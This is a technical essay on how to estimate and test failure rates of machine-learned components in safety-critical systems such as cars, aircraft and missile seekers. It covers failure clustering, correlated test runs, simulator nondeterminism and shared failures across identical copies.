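Learned components do differ from most written software in ways that affect how engineers can assess them. One difference is that they have no specification for each input. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Engineers can write partial rules, for example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function, which measures error during training, takes the place of a formal specification. Testers usually need a person to label the image before they can decide whether an output is correct.

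Failure regions are also hard to list in advance. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) describes a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Surgical markings on the skin influenced another system, designed to recognise melanoma. These flaws are easy to describe once found, but other failure regions have no simple description, because changes to an image too small for a person to notice can change the label a system gives it. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk may affect the measures against other risks.

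Developers therefore expect some errors to remain. Morikawa and Matsubara note that a learned component's output can be wrong even if its design and implementation followed a reliable process perfectly. Acceptance testers count these errors and compare the total with a limit.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues give an example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). A car's camera system must recognise stop signs, and the probability that it misses one without giving a warning must be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. The system can miss up to 148 of 100,000 test images of stop signs and still pass. They then suppose that 0.05% of real uses fall outside the tested conditions, for instance because a car meant for German roads crosses into France. They assume that the system fails in all of these cases, so the test must show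 a probability below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

Kläs and colleagues agree that learned components fail systematically. They justify using a failure probability because some faults are likely to remain and engineers have methods for estimating how often those faults will cause failures. They also require a separate argument that the developers removed as many faults as was reasonably practicable. This partly answers Daniels and Tudor's complaint about failure budgets, because developers who meet the target still have to look for flaws.

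These differences strengthen the practical case for using a failure rate. Proof and code review can establish less about a learned component, so more of the evidence has to come from statistical testing. The failure rates are also often high enough to measure well. A test with 148 failures gives a 95% margin of error of about 16% of the estimate, whereas a test with no failures gives only an upper limit.

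Having many failure regions can also make the rate more stable. Suppose the frequency of each scene type a classifier gets wrong varies independently by about 50% from place to place. The classifier's failure rate then varies by about 25% if there are 4 such types, all equally common, but by only about 2.5% if there are 400. If all 400 involve snow, however, their frequencies rise and fall together, and the rate varies by the full 50%. An assessor needs to know what the failures have in common before relying on a steady rate.

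The missing specification also makes the count less reliable. If 100 of the 100,000 images labeled as containing a stop sign did not contain one, a perfect system would appear to miss 100 signs. Label errors that would hardly matter for a target failure rate of 1 in 20 can account for most of the measured failures when the target is 1 in 1,000.

None of these reasons requires the failures to be random. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes statistical methods and concludes that they largely apply whether or not a component uses machine learning, though learned components need extra care with problems such as overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data.

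Delseny and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing the model's error rate with the rate the system can tolerate. If the model's rate is much higher, careful development won't be enough and the system needs an independent safeguard. If the two rates are similar, engineers must control both the model's errors and ordinary development mistakes, and keep the total within the limit. If the model's rate is much lower, development mistakes matter more and the existing standards are enough.

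### How AI safety standards classify the errors

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, keeps IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure and extends the list of measures against such failures to suit AI. It doesn't reclassify a learned model's errors as random hardware failures.

The full text of TR 5469 describes AI models as often deterministic, although their outputs seem probabilistic because their environments are so complex. For statistical evaluation, it advises engineers to analyse the model and then treat it as a normal mathematical model "but only with probabilistic behaviour". Braband and Schäbe use the same phrase in their list of steps, which also includes taking part of the budget for random failures. TR 5469 omits that step. It takes the input-stream view, describing a confidence limit on the error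 rate for a given input distribution, provided that the test data are similar enough to the data in use.

TR 5469 also suggests including rare but harmful events more often in the input data, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find dangerous errors, but if testers do it, the share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate in use. They would have to weight the results by how often each event occurs in use, as in the method Farr describes.

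A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to its scope, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* will contain requirements as well as guidance. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

The car industry has a further category, functional insufficiency, in which a system's intended function or performance is inadequate and creates a hazard even without a fault. ISO 21448 covers these hazards, and ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards. ISO's summary of the document's scope lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as separate causes of unsafe behaviour.

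*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. A light detector that loses sensitivity has a random hardware failure, and a firmware crash is a systematic fault. Interference from airborne particles that scatter light is a performance limitation. Some problems, such as poor calibration due to ageing, could fall under either standard.

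If a network runs exactly as its developers built it but mistakes a snowy bus for a truck, the error is best classified as an output insufficiency. It is still a systematic failure under IEC 61508. Engineers use the separate category mainly to determine which safety process to follow.

ISO/PAS 8800 allows numerical targets but doesn't explain where they should come from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the standard for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over.

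## Whether successive trials are independent

An error rate for an AI component usually means the share of images it gets wrong. But the camera on a car or a missile may produce 30 images a second, each showing nearly the same scene as the one before. If a classifier mistakes a snowy bus for a truck in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

The Bernoulli process requires independent trials, and whether a frozen, stateless classifier provides them depends on how its inputs arrive. Outcomes are independent if a tester draws each scene separately from the input distribution, whatever the failure region looks like, but not if the tester plays a video. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, point out that real situations can easily violate the independence assumption, yet much of the software reliability literature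 doesn't seriously address the problem.

### Why failures come in bursts

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, lists several reasons why one failed run makes the next failure more likely. The failure may have corrupted the program's memory, or the computer may be overloaded. The inputs may be moving gradually through a failure region and need more than one step to leave it. Or they may have reached conditions that the programmers found hard to handle, where failures are common. A stateless classifier has no memory to corrupt, but it is fully exposed to gradually moving inputs and difficult conditions.

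The effect of gradual movement depends on the shape of the failure region, because a small change in the input would usually give a right answer if wrong answers were scattered through the input space. Paul Ammann and John Knight checked this on student programs that read a list of radar points for an imaginary missile interceptor. They varied two of the inputs across a fine grid, kept the rest fixed and marked where the program failed. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Knight's report, gives the results, which a journal published in 1988. The failure regions had no correct answers inside them, and one cross-section had about 40 billion times the area of another.

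Ammann and Knight hoped to recover from failures by running the program again on slightly altered data. They moved each radar point by 0.01, on axes that ran from −40 to 40. For four of the seven faults they studied, the altered data almost always fell outside the failure region. For another fault, the program failed again 98% of the time, and a shift ten times as large reduced that rate only to 87%.

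Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, credit Ammann and Knight with the first description of failure regions. They show how to derive a region from a known fault in the source code by combining the conditions under which the program reaches the fault, the fault causes an error, and the error affects the output. A neural network has no faulty line of code to start from, so its testers have to rely on sampling.

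Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied how solid failure regions affect the timing of failures. He used two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor and whose faults he already knew. When he drew every input at random from its full range, the times between failures fitted a constant failure rate. He then changed each input by a small random step per cycle, as a real temperature or pressure might change. The overall failure rate stayed much the same, but the longer a program had run without a failure, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle. This is because the inputs are still next to the failure region when a program has just stopped failing, and have probably drifted far from it by the time the program has run correctly for a long time.

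Bishop mapped the failure regions of all 30 faults and found that each was a contiguous "blob", though many were angular or elongated. He expects failure regions in most programs to be contiguous too. For instance, if a programmer puts the boundary between two calculations in the wrong place, the program will be wrong for a range of neighbouring values.

He also simulated a blob that filled 10% of the input space, with inputs that moved by at most 3% of their range per cycle. With independent inputs, a program would average 9 successes between failures. In the simulation it averaged over 100. Once it had survived 100 cycles, the expected number of further successes was more than 1,000, and after a very long run without failure it exceeded 5,000. A tester who happened to start far from the blob could easily record 5,000 successes and, by the $3/p$ rule, claim a failure rate below 0.0006 when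 the true rate was roughly 0.1.

As long as the steps are small compared with the blob, halving their size doubles the average length of both the bursts of failures and the gaps between them, but doesn't change the share of failed cycles. Bishop warns that failures therefore arrive sooner when conditions change quickly, as when a pilot aborts a landing. If the inputs follow a fixed course instead of wandering, the chance of failure rises with the time since the last failure. A seeker flying towards a target is closer to this case, so a long run of correct frames early in the flight is less reassuring than it would be for a reactor monitor.

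Both experiments used small programs with numerical inputs, and an image classifier's failure regions may look different, especially near the boundary between two labels. Testers can measure how much the classifier's failures cluster by counting how often one misclassified frame follows another in recorded video.

### What a clean run shows when failures cluster

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of clustering that Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are the per-trial failure rate, $x$, which is the $p$ of the earlier formulas, and $L$, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If $L=x$, the trials are independent. If $L$ is larger than $x$, failures cluster, and so do successes.

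These two numbers also determine the probability that a failure follows a success. Over a long series, bursts of failures must start as often as they end. A burst ends in a fraction $x(1-L)$ of trials, and a fraction $1-x$ of trials are successes, so the probability of a failure after a success is

$$\frac{(1-L)\,x}{1-x}$$

For $n$ trials in a row to succeed, the first must succeed and no burst may start in the remaining $n-1$. The probability of this is

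$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-L)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001 and a tester runs 3,000 trials. If the trials are independent, the component passes them all about 5% of the time. If $L$ is 0.9, it passes them all about 74% of the time.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Average length of a burst | Chance of passing 3,000 trials | Effective number of trials |
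|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 300 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 30 |

The last column gives the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information as the ones run. For a clean run it is roughly $n(1-L)$, or the number of trials divided by the average length of a burst. If $L$ is 0.9, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If $L$ is 1, the first result repeats forever, so the component has a 99.9% chance of passing every trial, however many are run.

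At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of video. If a difficult scene typically stays in view for 10 seconds, a burst of failures lasts about 300 frames, and the video provides about as much evidence as 10 independent trials.

Clustering can also make a system more reliable. Suppose a single wrong frame in a flight of 1,000 would ruin the mission, and the failure rate is again 0.001. The chance of a flawless flight is about 37% if frames are independent, but about 90% if $L$ is 0.9, because the same number of wrong frames falls in fewer flights. Littlewood and Strigini therefore distinguish ignoring clustering in the tests, which makes the failure rate look better than the evidence justifies, from ignoring it in operation, which makes a long run without failures look less likely than it is. Someone who ignores it in both places may err in either direction.

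Klotz's model is a simplification in which each result depends only on the one before it and the strength of the dependence never changes. Salako and Zhao note that it can't represent a flight path that has worse weather at certain times of year. It doesn't reproduce Bishop's drifting inputs either, because it gives a new burst the same chance of starting however long the component has run without a failure.

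### How more successes can lower confidence

An assessor rarely knows $L$. Salako and Zhao ask what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the trials are independent. They consider a target of one failure in 10,000 demands and three hypothetical assessors who, before testing, are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets it. Each assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, where failures cluster, and another 5% to negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate. Salako and Zhao then use the least favourable prior distribution consistent with these beliefs to find the lowest confidence that the test results could justify.

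At first, as failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence rises almost as fast as it would for an assessor who had no doubts about independence. Then it rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero, while the confidence of the assessor without doubts approaches 100%. Only the possibility of positive correlation causes the fall. Allowing for negative correlation makes no visible difference, because a system whose failures alternated with successes would be unlikely to produce a long run without failures.

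A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this happens. An assessor considers three possibilities:

- The failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and trials are independent (75%).
- The failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and trials are independent (20%).
- The failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and every trial has the same result as the first (5%).

The table gives the assessor's confidence that the rate meets the target of 1 in 10,000. It also shows what that confidence would be if the assessor moved the last 5% to the 20%, and so had no doubt about independence.

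| Tests without a failure | Confidence with no doubt about independence | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Early successes mostly count against a bad system with independent trials, so confidence rises. But even the good system with independent trials should fail about once in 100,000 trials, so its chance of passing a million in a row is less than 1 in 20,000. A system whose results never change has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of trials, which makes it by far the better explanation after a million successes.

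This makes sense, because a million successes from a system that should have failed about ten times suggest that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy and an oracle that misses failures. The remedy is to investigate these possibilities, since running more of the same tests can't rule them out. If the assessor in the example could show that $L$ was no higher than 0.9, confidence would level off at about 94% instead of collapsing, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 in bursts of ten produces clean runs as often as a rate of 1 in 100,000 with independent trials.

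The fall to zero also depends on how conservative the method is. Salako and Zhao choose the least favourable prior separately for each number of tests, so their result is a lower limit on confidence. An assessor with good reason to think the correlation was weak could be more confident.

In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that assuming independence sometimes makes little difference. One example is a system that might have no faults, such as a simple reactor protection system. A perfect system can pass any number of tests, so perfection remains a good explanation for a long run without failures. If the assessor starts with 70% confidence in perfection and 5% in positive correlation, the conservative confidence rises towards about 93% without ever falling.

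If the component cannot be perfect, doubt about independence is harmless only when it is very small. Salako and Zhao calculate the upper bound on the failure rate that 100,000 failure-free tests support at 99% confidence. The bound is 0.000047 if the tests are independent, but a 0.35% probability that they are positively correlated raises it about 2,000 times, to 0.1.

Their most useful result for a classifier is that a few failures can restore confidence. If every trial repeated the result of the first, the tests would all succeed or all fail. A mixture rules this out, so later successes again count as evidence of a low failure rate. The test must be much longer, though, because each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the assessor initially believed in positive correlation at least as strongly as in the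 system meeting its design goal, a few isolated failures leave the conservative confidence at zero however many successes follow.

Classifiers usually fail some of the time in tests, so their testers can estimate how clustered the failures are instead of guessing. In the stop-sign test, with 148 misses in 100,000 images, the margin of error was about 16%. If the images came from video and 90% of misses followed another miss, the margin would be about 70%. Clustering loses even more information here than in a run without failures, because bursts vary in length as well as in number.

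### Pai's aircraft braking example

Pai's system for spotting "No Entry" signs turns a safety target for a whole encounter into an error rate for a single image, so the result depends heavily on how misses cluster. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so losing the system's warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment divided this limit among the system's parts and allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. Because flights pass two signs on average, the target for a taxi operation in which a sign is present is 2 in 10,000.

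The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system looks for signs from at most 85 metres away. It must leave the pilot 3 seconds to react and enough room to brake. At full speed the aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to process the 12 images. The rule for confirming a sign counts detections regardless of their order.

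Pai models the 12 images as independent trials, each with the same probability $q$ of a miss. If the rule needs at least 6 detections, the system fails when there are 7 or more misses. The probability of this is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,q^{i}(1-q)^{12-i}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ images are misses, and the remaining factors give the probability of each such pattern. The sum equals the target of 0.0002 when $q$ is about 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. Thresholds of 5 to 7 detections would allow miss rates between roughly 0.09 and 0.18. A lower threshold tolerates more misses but would also make false alarms more likely, an effect the calculation leaves out.

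Under this calculation, a network that misses one sign in ten is good enough for a target of 2 in 10,000. Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming that successive trials are independent.

Pai admits that the independence assumption is false. The images form a correlated series, and since the network is deterministic and stateless, its responses are correlated too. He defends the model on the grounds that it is used only to set the requirements. Testers checking the finished system against those requirements must use realistic image sequences and may not assume independence. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, so a system that meets the requirements will meet the safety target.

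This defence works for the requirement on the whole encounter, which testers can check directly. It doesn't work for the 10% limit on its own, because a network can meet that limit exactly and still miss far too many signs. As an illustration, which is not in Pai's paper, suppose that the rule needs 6 of 12 detections and that the network misses the sign in 10% of images:

| How misses depend on one another | Misses per image | Missed encounters |
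|---|---|---|
| Images are independent | 10% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Glare hides the sign throughout 1% of approaches; other misses are independent | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| All 12 images are detected or missed together | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The network gets the same score in all three cases when it is scored image by image. But it beats the target by a factor of four in the top row, and misses it by a factor of 50 in the middle row and 500 in the bottom row. Real sequences are probably most like the middle row, because camera noise varies from image to image while the sun, the weather and the paint on the sign hardly change in 1.2 seconds.

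### Making the whole encounter the trial

Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a trial long enough that successive trials are independent in real use. For a spacecraft, they suggest a whole mission or a phase of one. For the braking system, a trial would be one complete approach to a sign, scored once on whether the system confirmed the sign. The images within an approach can then depend on one another in any way, because the test result already reflects that dependence.

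Another option is to count bursts instead of failures. If bursts are far apart, their starting times are nearly independent even though the failures inside them are not. This suits a system that a single failure would destroy. Littlewood and Strigini add that if a spacecraft can survive a short burst but not a long one, engineers need to know how long the bursts last as well as how often they occur. The braking system can tolerate 6 misses in 12 images but not 7, so a burst count alone would not be enough for it either.

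The drawback of testing whole encounters is that it takes many trials. A tester needs only 29 independent images without a miss to support a miss rate below 10% per image with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 2 in 10,000 per encounter takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, or about 24,000 if the tester plans to allow one miss. At 50 approaches a day, the 15,000 would take 300 days. Simulation would be quicker, but the claim would then depend on whether the simulator reproduces glare, dirt and worn paint as they occur at real airports.

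Testing individual images instead of encounters may save less work than it seems to. Pai calculates that it takes 26,393 independent samples to measure the network's miss rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. He notes that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods might need fewer. If the 12 images from each approach were independent, about 2,200 approaches would be enough. If the network always detected all 12 or missed all 12, it would take 26,393 approaches, more than the direct test of encounters requires.

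Developers can use the miss rate per image to compare versions of a network and reject poor ones with less testing, then use whole approaches to support the final claim. If they can test only a few thousand approaches, they can still make a weaker claim. For example, 3,000 approaches without a missed sign support the claim that the miss rate per approach is below 1 in 1,000.

Whole encounters can also depend on one another. Fifty approaches on one afternoon share the same weather, camera and perhaps a smear on the lens. Littlewood and Strigini describe a case in which some missions have a high failure rate and others a low one, for reasons nobody has identified. A few long tests could then all come from the low-rate missions by chance. The tester needs approaches from many airports, seasons and times of day, in the proportions expected in service. 15,000 approaches to a handful of signs would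 be equivalent to far fewer than 15,000 independent trials.

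## What repeating a test scenario adds

Repeated approaches to a sign provide less information about the network's failure rate the more closely they resemble each other. In the extreme case, a tester records the images from a single approach and plays them to the network 100 times. Because the network is deterministic, every run ends the same way, so the last 99 add no information about its failure rate.

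Exact reruns still help check the test itself. If the results differ, either the component isn't deterministic or something changed that the tester thought was fixed. The engineers who tested the Idaho reactor's shutdown system used reruns this way when tracing their one failed case to the test equipment.

Restoring the same starting state can be hard, because restarting a system before every run doesn't always put it in a defined state. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, retells a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the leftover contents to seed its random number generator. When someone wrote code to set that memory to zero, the generator stopped working properly.

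*SUV* (2026), a paper on a self-driving system, reports six evaluations on the same 12,146 driving scenes, with the weights and random seed fixed. Each gave an average score of 90.84 out of 100. The developers present this only as evidence that the calculation is reproducible. A different set of scenes would have given a different average. Scores varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 17.84, so if the scenes are independent, the average has a standard error of $17.84/\sqrt{12{,}146}$, or about 0.16. Counting all six runs of every scene as separate trials would give 0.07, and using only the spread of the six averages would give zero.

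*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle phone calls, ran each agent three times on the same 100 simulated calls. The paper warns that its error bars cover only variation between repeat runs, not uncertainty about the choice of scenarios. If an agent completed the same 70 calls in all three runs, its error bar would have zero length, but a different set of 100 scenarios could easily change the result by 5 percentage points.

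### Counting imperfect repeats

Reruns in the real world are never exact. When a crew flies a seeker ten times at the same truck parked in snow, the sun moves between flights, the approach angle shifts slightly and the sensor noise changes. The classifier therefore receives new images on each flight and may succeed on one and fail on the next. But the truck, the snow and the background stay the same, so a second flight adds some information, though less than an independent trial would.

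Littlewood and Strigini explain that two runs are completely independent only if every variable that might affect the outcome takes an unrelated value in each run. They call this overkill in a sense, since many of the variables will turn out not to matter, but testers need it because they don't know which ones matter.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Their solution also works for test flights. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. If a tester makes $n$ runs in total, with $m$ runs of each scenario, the effective number of trials is

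$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from comparing variances. If all $n$ runs are independent, the variance of the measured failure rate is $p(1-p)/n$. If the $m$ runs of each scenario have correlation $r$, the variance is multiplied by $1+(m-1)r$, because each run varies together with the $m-1$ others in its group. Dividing $n$ by that factor gives the effective number of trials. Each run here has a single verdict, so the factor doesn't account for the clustering of video frames within a run.

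The seeker in the earlier example always fails on 4 of 1,000 equally common scene types. A tester needs about 750 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.4%. Suppose the tester instead draws 75 scenes at random, flies each one 10 times and sees no failures.

| Correlation between runs of a scene | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a classifier with a 0.4% failure rate passes |
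|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 395 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 2.2% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 82 | 3.6% | 72% |
| 1 | 75 | 3.9% | 74% |

The seeker belongs in the bottom row, because it always gives the same result on the same type of scene. It passes whenever the 75 scenes include none of its bad types, which happens about 74% of the time. A tester who counted 750 trials would claim a failure rate below 0.4%, but the flights support only a rate below 3.9%.

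Flying the same scenarios more often doesn't help much. As the number of flights per scenario, $m$, grows, the effective number of trials approaches the number of scenarios divided by the correlation, $r$. For example, 75 scenarios with a correlation of 0.5 provide at most 150 effective trials, even if the crew flies each one a thousand times.

The middle rows are approximations, because the chance of a clean record also depends on how the failures are spread among the scenes. Suppose a classifier has 8 bad scene types out of 1,000 and fails on half of its flights against each. Its failure rate is still 0.4%, and the correlation is about 0.5. Ten flights against a bad type will almost certainly include a failure, so the classifier passes only if the test includes none of the 8. The chance of this is about 55%, compared with 58% in the table. When failures are rare, the formula tends to be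 cautious in this way, overestimating the chance of a clean record.

Testers can estimate $r$ by running some scenarios twice and counting how often the two results disagree. The expected share of disagreements is $2p(1-p)(1-r)$. If 10% of runs fail and 3% of pairs disagree, $r$ is about 0.83. When failures are rare, agreement can be high without a high correlation. If only 0.4% of runs fail, two independent runs would agree 99.2% of the time because both usually succeed, and 99.6% agreement would mean a correlation of only about 0.5. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate $r$ from the results, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count each scenario once.

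### How much simulated reruns vary

A simulator with a fixed random seed should repeat a test exactly, but popular driving simulators often don't. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined five combinations of simulator, driving system and test generator. They ran 1,000 random tests on each of four combinations and 100 on the fifth, which was slower, and repeated every test 10 times. They counted the tests that passed on some runs and failed on others.

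In the simplest combination, where a car only had to stay in its lane on an empty road, about 1% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. In the worst combination, up to 74% did, depending on the safety requirement. In one test, a car came up behind a bicycle. Every run started from the same scene, but the car hit the bicycle on one run and not on another.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios 10 times each in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The number of traffic violations differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). This is a looser standard than a change from pass to fail, since runs with one and two collisions both fail. With a different driving system in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied.

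In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two recordings of the same scenario first differed within the first three observations that the simulator sent to the driving system, so the most likely source was the way the simulator set up the scene, not the driving system. In MetaDrive, the difference was traced to the driving system itself in 9 of the 71 diverging scenarios.

Timing is a common cause of variation between identical runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving simulation that varied over 30 identical runs even without added sensor noise, partly because its programs exchanged data without fixed timing. For a simulated mobile robot, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists image processing, communication delays and the varying speed of the neural network among the possible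 causes.

A short series of reruns can miss rare variation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports early tests in which 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, but in the other three the simulated road users strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The researchers then repeated six CARLA scenarios 1,000 times each. The largest deviation was 59 centimetres, in a scenario where a car hit a pedestrian. When they excluded everything after a collision and all runs on a heavily loaded computer, every deviation was below 1 centimetre.

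These differences are new evidence about a component only if they resemble differences that will occur in use. A bicycle a few centimetres further left is a realistic variation. But Amini and colleagues also saw a simulated car leave the road for no apparent reason, cross a car park and crash into a building in one run of a test, while another run of the same test was uneventful. That failure may be better evidence about the simulator than about the driving software.

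In three of Amini and colleagues' set-ups, a search that ran each test 10 times and kept the worst result found between 12 and 888 more failures than a search that ran each test once. Keeping the worst result is a sensible way to look for dangerous scenes, but it overstates the failure rate per run. For the classifier that fails half the time on 8 scene types, it would mark about 0.8% of scenes as failures, twice the true rate per flight.

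### Near-duplicate images

A collection of test photographs can contain unplanned repeats. Ten photographs of one stop sign, taken seconds apart, are ten different inputs, but they show the same sign in the same weather. In the stop-sign test, the margin of error was about 16% if the 100,000 images were independent. If they instead showed 10,000 signs ten times each, with a correlation of 0.8 between results for the same sign, they would provide as much information as about 12,200 independent images, and the margin would be about 46%.

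Duplicates reduce a score's precision more when they are concentrated in one scene. Suppose a test set contains 900 different scenes and 100 nearly identical pictures of one truck, which the classifier gets either all right or all wrong. The truck accounts for a tenth of the score, and the score is only as precise as one from about 92 independent images. If the tester keeps only one picture of the truck, the score is as precise as one from 901 independent images.

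If training has already fitted the classifier to a near-duplicate of a test image, a correct label on that image is weak evidence that the classifier can handle new scenes.

### More runs or new conditions

Defence test statisticians generally prefer testing new conditions to repeating old ones, at least in simulation. *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023) summarises recommendations from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Miller works. He favours space-filling designs, which spread the test points across all the conditions of interest, and argues that repeating a point is less useful than adding one elsewhere. He had not yet seen a space-filling design in the statistical literature that repeated any point. His example tests a simulated paper aeroplane in 300 runs with no repeats, varying its speed, the angle of the throw and the way it is folded.

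The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) also treats the design of physical experiments and the design of deterministic computer experiments as separate topics. The distinction makes sense because repeating a physical test shows how much the result varies under nominally identical conditions, while a deterministic simulation has no such variation.

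A space-filling design is good at finding failure regions, but it doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur, so the tester must weight the results by region before estimating a failure rate.

In live tests, repeats can be worthwhile because new scenes cost more. Suppose setting up a scene costs $C$ and each flight costs $c$. The number of flights per scene that gives the most effective trials for the money is

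$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If a new scene costs nine times as much as a flight and the correlation is 0.5, the best choice is 3 flights per scene. Ten flights per scene would be slightly worse value than one. If the correlation is 0.9 or higher, the crew should fly each scene only once.

### Retesting after a fix

When a classifier fails a test, its developers may retrain it and run the failed scene again. If the retrained classifier is deterministic and the input is exactly the same, one success proves that it handles that input correctly.

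One success is much weaker evidence if the scene fails only some of the time. If a scene used to fail on half of its runs and the fix did nothing, it still has a 50% chance of passing the next run and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. If it used to fail on one run in ten, it takes 29 successes in a row to reach similar confidence. Repetition is the right method here because the tester is asking about one particular scene.

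The effect on the overall failure rate is harder to determine. Suppose the developers fix one of the seeker's 4 bad scene types. If nothing else changes, the rate falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, but they can't calculate this without knowing how often that type occurs and how many other bad types remain. If retraining also makes the seeker fail on two types it used to handle, the rate rises to 0.5%.

Rerunning the whole original test can catch some of these new errors, but it can't replace a new test. Consider a much worse classifier with 40 bad scene types, each making up one in a thousand encounters, for a failure rate of 4%. A test of 750 random scenes would expose about 21 of those types. Suppose the developers fix all 21 and break nothing. The new version is certain to pass the same 750 scenes, and a careless tester would then claim a failure rate below 0.4%, when the real rate would be about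 1.9%. To support the claim, the tester has to draw 750 new scenes that the developers have not used for training.

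## Failures shared by every identical copy

Flying 50 copies of a seeker at one scene is much like flying one copy 50 times. The copies have the same frozen weights and therefore the same failure region, so a scene that defeats one defeats them all. This limits what a tester can learn from a large fleet, and it means many weapons can fail together in use.

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, but separately manufactured parts are less alike. Two valves of the same design wear at different speeds, and when one cracks the other usually keeps working. Valves can share a flaw, such as one caused by a batch of poor steel, but usually only some of them are made from that batch.

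### Fifty copies of one seeker

Suppose an armed force launches 50 copies of the seeker that fails on 4 of its 1,000 scene types. If each copy meets its own randomly chosen scene, the expected number of failures is $50\times0.004=0.2$, and the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.996^{50}$, or about 18%. If all 50 meet the same randomly chosen scene, the expected number is still 0.2, but either none fails, which happens 99.6% of the time, or all 50 do.

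| How the copies meet scenes | Expected failures | Chance of any failure | Chance of 10 or more failures | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate scenes | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in $10^{14}$ | 1 in $10^{120}$ |
| 5 scenes, 10 copies at each | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 1 in $10^{12}$ |
| 1 scene for all copies | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

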